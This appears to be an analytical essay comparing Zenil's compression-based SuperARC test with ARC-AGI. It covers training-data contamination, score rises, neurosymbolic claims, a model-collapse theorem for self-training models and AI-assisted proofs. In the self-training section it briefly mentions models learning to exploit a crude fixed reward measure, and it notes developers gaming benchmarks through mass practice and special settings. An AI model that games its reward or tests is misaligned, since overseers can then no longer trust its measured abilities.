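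CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses compression differently. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how it trains a tiny neural network from scratch on one puzzle at a time, seeking the shortest description of that puzzle. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the original ARC-AGI with no other training data. This score is far below human level, but it shows that compression can find rules people recognise as correct.

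### Leaks

A fixed set of puzzles can leak into training data. As a remedy, the SuperARC group points to the test's ability to generate new items of rising complexity with little effort. Chollet sees easy generation as a weakness, because if test-makers can produce unlimited items, developers can too, and can then get a high score by training a system on them. He criticised the C-test, SuperARC's forerunner, on these grounds, arguing that a developer who worked out the program that generates the items could solve every one.

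For example, the small model that Meta trained for the KoLMogorov Test mastered its generator's sequences but not real data. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues answer that no program can master algorithmic complexity in general, so their test can never run out. That is true in theory, but short items do run out, because there are only 4,096 binary strings of twelve digits and a developer could train on all of them.

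ARC-AGI relies on secrecy instead. People write its puzzles by hand. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles that commercial models are tested on and 120 fully private ones. Chollet and colleagues still believe that knowledge of the test has got into the leading models. When they checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. These are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the test.

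The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, explains how this could raise scores without a leak of the hidden puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not, but can't say how much it raised scores. Making the puzzles by hand therefore did not prevent the mass practice that Chollet feared. The foundation responds by making the hidden puzzles differ more from the public ones, and by replacing the test when models catch up.

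### How ARC-AGI scores rose

The foundation has replaced ARC-AGI twice. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires more reasoning steps, and people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. In a paper that May, Chollet's team reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. According to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

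ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. Its games come with no instructions, so players have to discover the controls and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people new to the game. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, according to *Schema* (2026), which describes a solver for these games. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November.

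Those last two scores come from an adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

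OpenAI had pressed this point in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after an earlier model did surprisingly badly. Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it is fair to use general settings open to all users but not software built for the test.

Even a perfect score does not measure intelligence as Chollet defines it. His formula divides by prior knowledge, and outsiders don't know how many similar puzzles or games were in these models' training data. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions but not computation, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

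### One score up, the other down

SuperARC scores fell while scores on human-centred tests were rising. Zenil takes this as a sign that developers are tuning their models to look intelligent by human standards. If he is right, the two kinds of test measure different abilities.

The rise to 100% can't settle this, because the published SuperARC table stops at models from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro is a better comparison because it has a score on both tests. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without extra software, but all 100 of its answers on SuperARC-seq were wrong.

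It would be strange for a model to infer nearly a third of these unfamiliar rules and then fail to find a formula for even the simplest binary sequence. Some gap could arise because drawing a grid is a different task from writing a formula, and practice on similar puzzles may have inflated the 31%. But a gap this large strengthens the suspicion that the prompt or the marking was at fault. The episode with OpenAI's settings shows that a test setup can easily hide what a model can do.

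GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are also evidence against a sharp division. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact algebraic shorthand for each game's objects and rules, then used it to plan. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So a model that excels at a human-centred test also condenses an unfamiliar world into a few rules and predicts from them, which is very close to what Zenil means by intelligence.

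It would help to test the same models on the same rules in both formats. Researchers could present SuperARC's sequences as rows of coloured squares to continue, and ask for a formula as well as a grid in ARC-AGI's puzzles. If models could continue the rows but not write the formulas, their difficulty would be in expressing rules rather than finding them. If they failed at both, Zenil's case would be much stronger.

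Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at either test and still lack common sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, warns that ARC-AGI may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet established whether success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

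## Whether language models need symbolic methods: Zenil's conclusion and its reception

The SuperARC abstract ends with the claim that further progress in AI "can only be achieved in combination with symbolic approaches". Symbolic methods work with explicit rules, programs or logic, while a neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that training adjusts. A neurosymbolic system uses both. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that they "prove and conclude" this claim, but their proof covers much less than that.

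Their theorem links ideal compression to ideal prediction and doesn't mention neural networks. A language model that predicted as well as the best short program would satisfy it just as a symbolic system would. To reach his conclusion, Zenil must also assume that training on text can't produce a predictor that comes close. The article's closest argument for this is that CTM, with unlimited computing, would find the best answer to any computable question, whereas nobody has shown that a language model would. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that language models would fail, and CTM's own guarantee is of little use on real computers, which can list only very small programs.

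The experiments don't establish the premise either. They compare language models with CTM/BDM, but the conclusion is about combining the two, and the article reports no test of a combination. The group could have let a model run its formula, check whether the digits matched and try again. If that had raised a model's score from zero to a respectable level, it would have been direct evidence for Zenil's view. The results suggest that models up to late 2025 did badly on this task with this prompt. The word "only" goes beyond those results, and it fits poorly with the later test by Ozelim and Zenil, in which accuracy rose with model size.

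### What counts as symbolic

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call the CTM/BDM pair "the purest form of neurosymbolic computation". The symbolic half is CTM's table of small programs, and the other half counts repeats. They compare the pair to a transformer, the network design behind LLMs, because both look for short-range and long-range patterns.

The comparison is loose because BDM contains no neural network and isn't trained on anything. A transformer learns which distant parts of a text are related, while BDM only detects that a block has occurred before. "Neuro" here means "statistical", so a good score for BDM is weak evidence about hybrids that contain a language model.

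The group's list of symbolic additions to LLMs is also broad. It includes retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, and agentic workflows, in which a program calls the model repeatedly and lets it use tools. It also includes guardrails, which are rules that block certain outputs, and even long-context models, which can process more text at once. The first three put records, procedures or rules outside the network. A longer context is harder to describe as symbolic, since the same kind of network is just processing more text. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues complain that developers mostly treat such things as add-ons. They want symbolic methods in the model's core, for example in the measure of error that training reduces.

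This definition is so wide that almost every commercial chatbot is already neurosymbolic. Zenil more or less accepts this, and told Nautilus that it makes a pure LLM difficult to evaluate. It also makes the SuperARC table hard to interpret. If the tested chatbots had symbolic parts, their zeros are not evidence about language models alone; otherwise, the zeros are weak evidence about the systems people now use.

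The article takes the second view. According to the article, the models tested were not Turing-complete (able in principle to run any program) because they had finite contexts and ordinary decoding. A laptop also fails this standard, since its memory is finite. Hernández-Orallo argues instead that the text a model writes while reasoning serves as a working tape, so his own test treats an LLM as the universal computer and prompts as its programs. If he is right, a reasoning model can carry out symbolic computation without added software.

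### Who has endorsed and criticised the work

Two well-known sceptics endorsed SuperARC in the King's College London announcement of April 2025. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, said the study "fits with what I've been arguing for years" and that a new approach is needed. Mark Bishop, an emeritus professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, was more guarded. He found the arguments compelling, said that LLMs fall short "according to the SuperARC metrics", and thought BDM worth exploring further. Both commented on a version released more than a year before the journal article. The article cites earlier work by each of them to support its doubts about AI. Their comments show that the work appeals to people who already held its conclusion, and neither describes an independent check of the results.

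Independent assessments are scarce. Nature Communications names one reviewer, Yuqing Kong, and thanks at least one other, who is anonymous. Much of the remaining discussion comes from Zenil's circle, including a talk from King's College London titled *Why LLMs Can't Escape the Pattern-Matching Prison if They Don't Learn Recursive Compression*.

Hernández-Orallo's October 2026 paper appears to be the only substantial scholarly critique. Besides faulting the choice of sequences, he observes that SuperARC repeats much of the programme of his C-test, whose C already stood for comprehension. He also rejects the idea that remembered knowledge is contamination. He argues that someone who continues "William I, William II, Henry I" is using knowledge legitimately, and that most hard problems need both retrieval and transformation. If so, finding that a model relies on memory shows that it is stronger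 in retrieval than in transformation, not that it lacks intelligence.

### Models that train on their own output

In January 2026, Zenil gave a second argument for symbolic methods in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026). The paper disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people. It models one route to this, a language model that trains on text it has written.

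Let P be the true distribution of data, roughly how often each possible text occurs in the world, and let Q_t be the model's version of it after t rounds. In each round, a share α_t of the training signal comes from outside and the model generates the rest:

training mix = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

The next model learns to match this mix as closely as possible. If the outside share stays at 10% and every match is perfect, each model is closer to the true distribution than the one before. After 20 rounds, the model's distribution is about 12% (0.9^20) the first model's and 88% the true one. Zenil's negative results concern the case in which the outside share, α_t, shrinks towards zero.

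One failure is a loss of variety, which Zenil calls entropy decay. Suppose one text in 10,000 is of a rare type and the model trains on 1,000 of its own samples. There is about a 90% chance that the samples include none of that type. In that case, a model that fits its samples exactly will give the type zero probability and never produce it again. Over many rounds, the rare cases disappear and only the most common ones remain.

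The other failure is drift. Each round of training adds a small random error to the model's average output. Outside data pull the average back towards the truth, but without them the errors accumulate as a random walk whose variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

SuperARC promises in its introduction "a formal mathematical proof of the inevitability of model collapse", but its proofs cover narrower cases. The proof that variety is lost applies only to loops with no outside data. A shrinking share of outside data does not by itself cause collapse. Suppose the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, tending to zero. If each model matches its training distribution perfectly, only 1/(n + 1) of the first model remains after n rounds, so the system still converges to the truth. The damage comes from the errors that each round adds. Zenil's proof of drift assumes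 that these errors stay the same size, though a developer could reduce them by using larger samples.

A more important problem is how Zenil applies the mathematics to an intelligence explosion. He argues that such scenarios assume increasingly autonomous systems, and that autonomy means a vanishing outside signal. But the paper counts simulators, feedback from the environment and answers checked by an external verifier as outside signal. A system could work without people and still run its code, carry out experiments and check its proofs. The theorem would not apply to such a system, even though it would be autonomous.

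Zenil anticipates part of this. He grants that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved by playing itself because the rules of the game settle who has won, but he replies that no perfect verifier exists in open-ended domains such as language. He argues that a trained model used as a judge can degrade along with the system it judges, and that a model will learn to exploit a crude fixed measure. This worry is reasonable, and *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) supports the distinction behind it: compiling or running a program provides an outside check on training data that a model's review of its own code does not.

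Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* discusses a blog post that presented Zenil's result as mathematical proof that AI cannot improve itself. The essay points out that Zenil explicitly says the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". It calls the theorem one "about a system nobody is building", because the methods that work in practice all keep some external source of truth, such as unit tests, proof checkers or a stronger teacher model. The essay blames the popularisers for the exaggeration and calls Zenil's version honest, which is a little generous given his paper's introduction and its subtitle, "The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis".

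*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts Zenil's "theorem-shaped claim" with the more optimistic view that collapse is an engineering problem. It cites work suggesting that self-play can avoid collapse if developers control which data enter training and keep rewards tied to something real.

Zenil's remedy is to search for programs. A learner that finds the program "print even numbers" behind 2, 4, 6, 8 can recover the numbers missing from its sample. A program also can't drift by tiny amounts, because any change makes it a different program. The paper reports no experiment with this remedy, which also relies on the world being simple enough for the shortest program to be the right one. Zenil counts this preference for simplicity as information from outside the loop. Neural networks have built-in preferences too, and the paper doesn't explain why those shouldn't also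 count as outside information.

### What AI mathematics shows

AI's results in mathematics are the hardest to reconcile with the view that language models only recombine what they have read. When Nautilus raised the subject in June 2026, Zenil agreed that AI systems had proved decades-old problems "in a very creative way", but said that they "are no longer LLMs on their own" because symbolic systems are connected to them. This explanation fits some results better than others.

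Erdős Problem 1196 is a 60-year-old question about primitive sets, or sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, solved it with ChatGPT. According to Nautilus, the AI produced the main logical breakthrough and leading mathematicians then verified it. Nautilus mentions no proof checker or other symbolic software. Its account doesn't support Zenil's answer, but it also doesn't establish that the model worked unaided, because ChatGPT can run code.

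In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had built a large body of theory. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Known methods took roughly n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2, but the new one lowers it to 1.9992. They had also assumed that the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network could not go below 3, and it is now 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) soon followed. It isn't clear what software, if any, the model used to find the argument.

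The Riemann hypothesis is the case that best fits Zenil's answer. The conjecture, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

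Lean is clearly symbolic, and it is hard to see how anyone could have trusted 17 million lines without it. But its basic job is to check proofs, and the ideas for this one came from elsewhere. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes Lean as testing whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The case therefore supports the claim that AI needs symbolic methods to verify long arguments, but gives much less support to the SuperARC group's claim that models need them to abstract.

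It also falls outside Zenil's self-training theorem, because its ground truth comes from a proof checker and the theorem exempts systems whose ground truth is "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment".

Zenil's conclusion would be more convincing if he said what result would refute it. One test would give the same model a set of open problems twice, once with code, search and proof checkers and once with only its own written reasoning, and have people judge the proofs. If the unaided model made discoveries nearly as often, it would not need symbolic software to find them. Zenil could still argue that the model had relied on symbolic methods in training, since developers often reward models when a unit test or proof checker accepts their work. That is a fair point, but the symbolic system would then have helped train the model without being part of it. Ruling out this explanation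 would take a second model trained without machine-checked rewards. If that model also proved new theorems, the claim that progress "can only" come from combining language models with symbolic methods would be false. If both models failed without symbolic tools, Zenil would have much better evidence than the SuperARC table provides.

The low SuperARC scores are compatible with all of this. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, argues that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures alone don't show a lack of general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show broad ability either. But such a proof does make it hard to defend the explanation of the SuperARC results that Zenil gave Nautilus, which was that these systems can do nothing new once they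 run out of examples.

### Zenil's change of mind, and the risks

In the same interview, published a week after the journal article, Zenil gave a milder verdict than the article's. He described two schools of thought, one that sees LLMs as parrots and a deep-learning school that expects pattern matching and more data to be enough for general intelligence. He said he had been somewhere in the middle but now thinks, to his surprise, that the deep-learning school is "more right than I believed at the beginning".

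Zenil still describes himself as very sceptical and thinks that symbolic methods were needed all along. But he now says that LLMs compress algorithms and a model of the world, and that they can do some very basic abstract reasoning. This is a real concession, because compressing algorithms is what SuperARC was built to test for. The remaining disagreement is about how far such compression can go without symbolic methods.

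On risk, Zenil expects people to understand less and less of what AI finds, and science to become "almost like a form of archeology", with researchers interpreting results that machines have already reached. The Riemann proof came five months later and fits this description well. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Zenil doesn't think anyone could enforce a cap limiting AI to systems we can understand. He asks what would stop developers in other countries, such as China, from going ahead if Anthropic held back a model.

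Zenil stresses the danger of misuse. AI systems can now hack other systems, he says, and the more powerful they become, the easier it will be for bad actors to do damage. He takes some comfort from the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which many people feared would lead to home-made viruses but so far has not. His theory is that few people want to do harm and most are too lazy to try. Laziness may not be such a protection with AI, since the system can do the work for its user.
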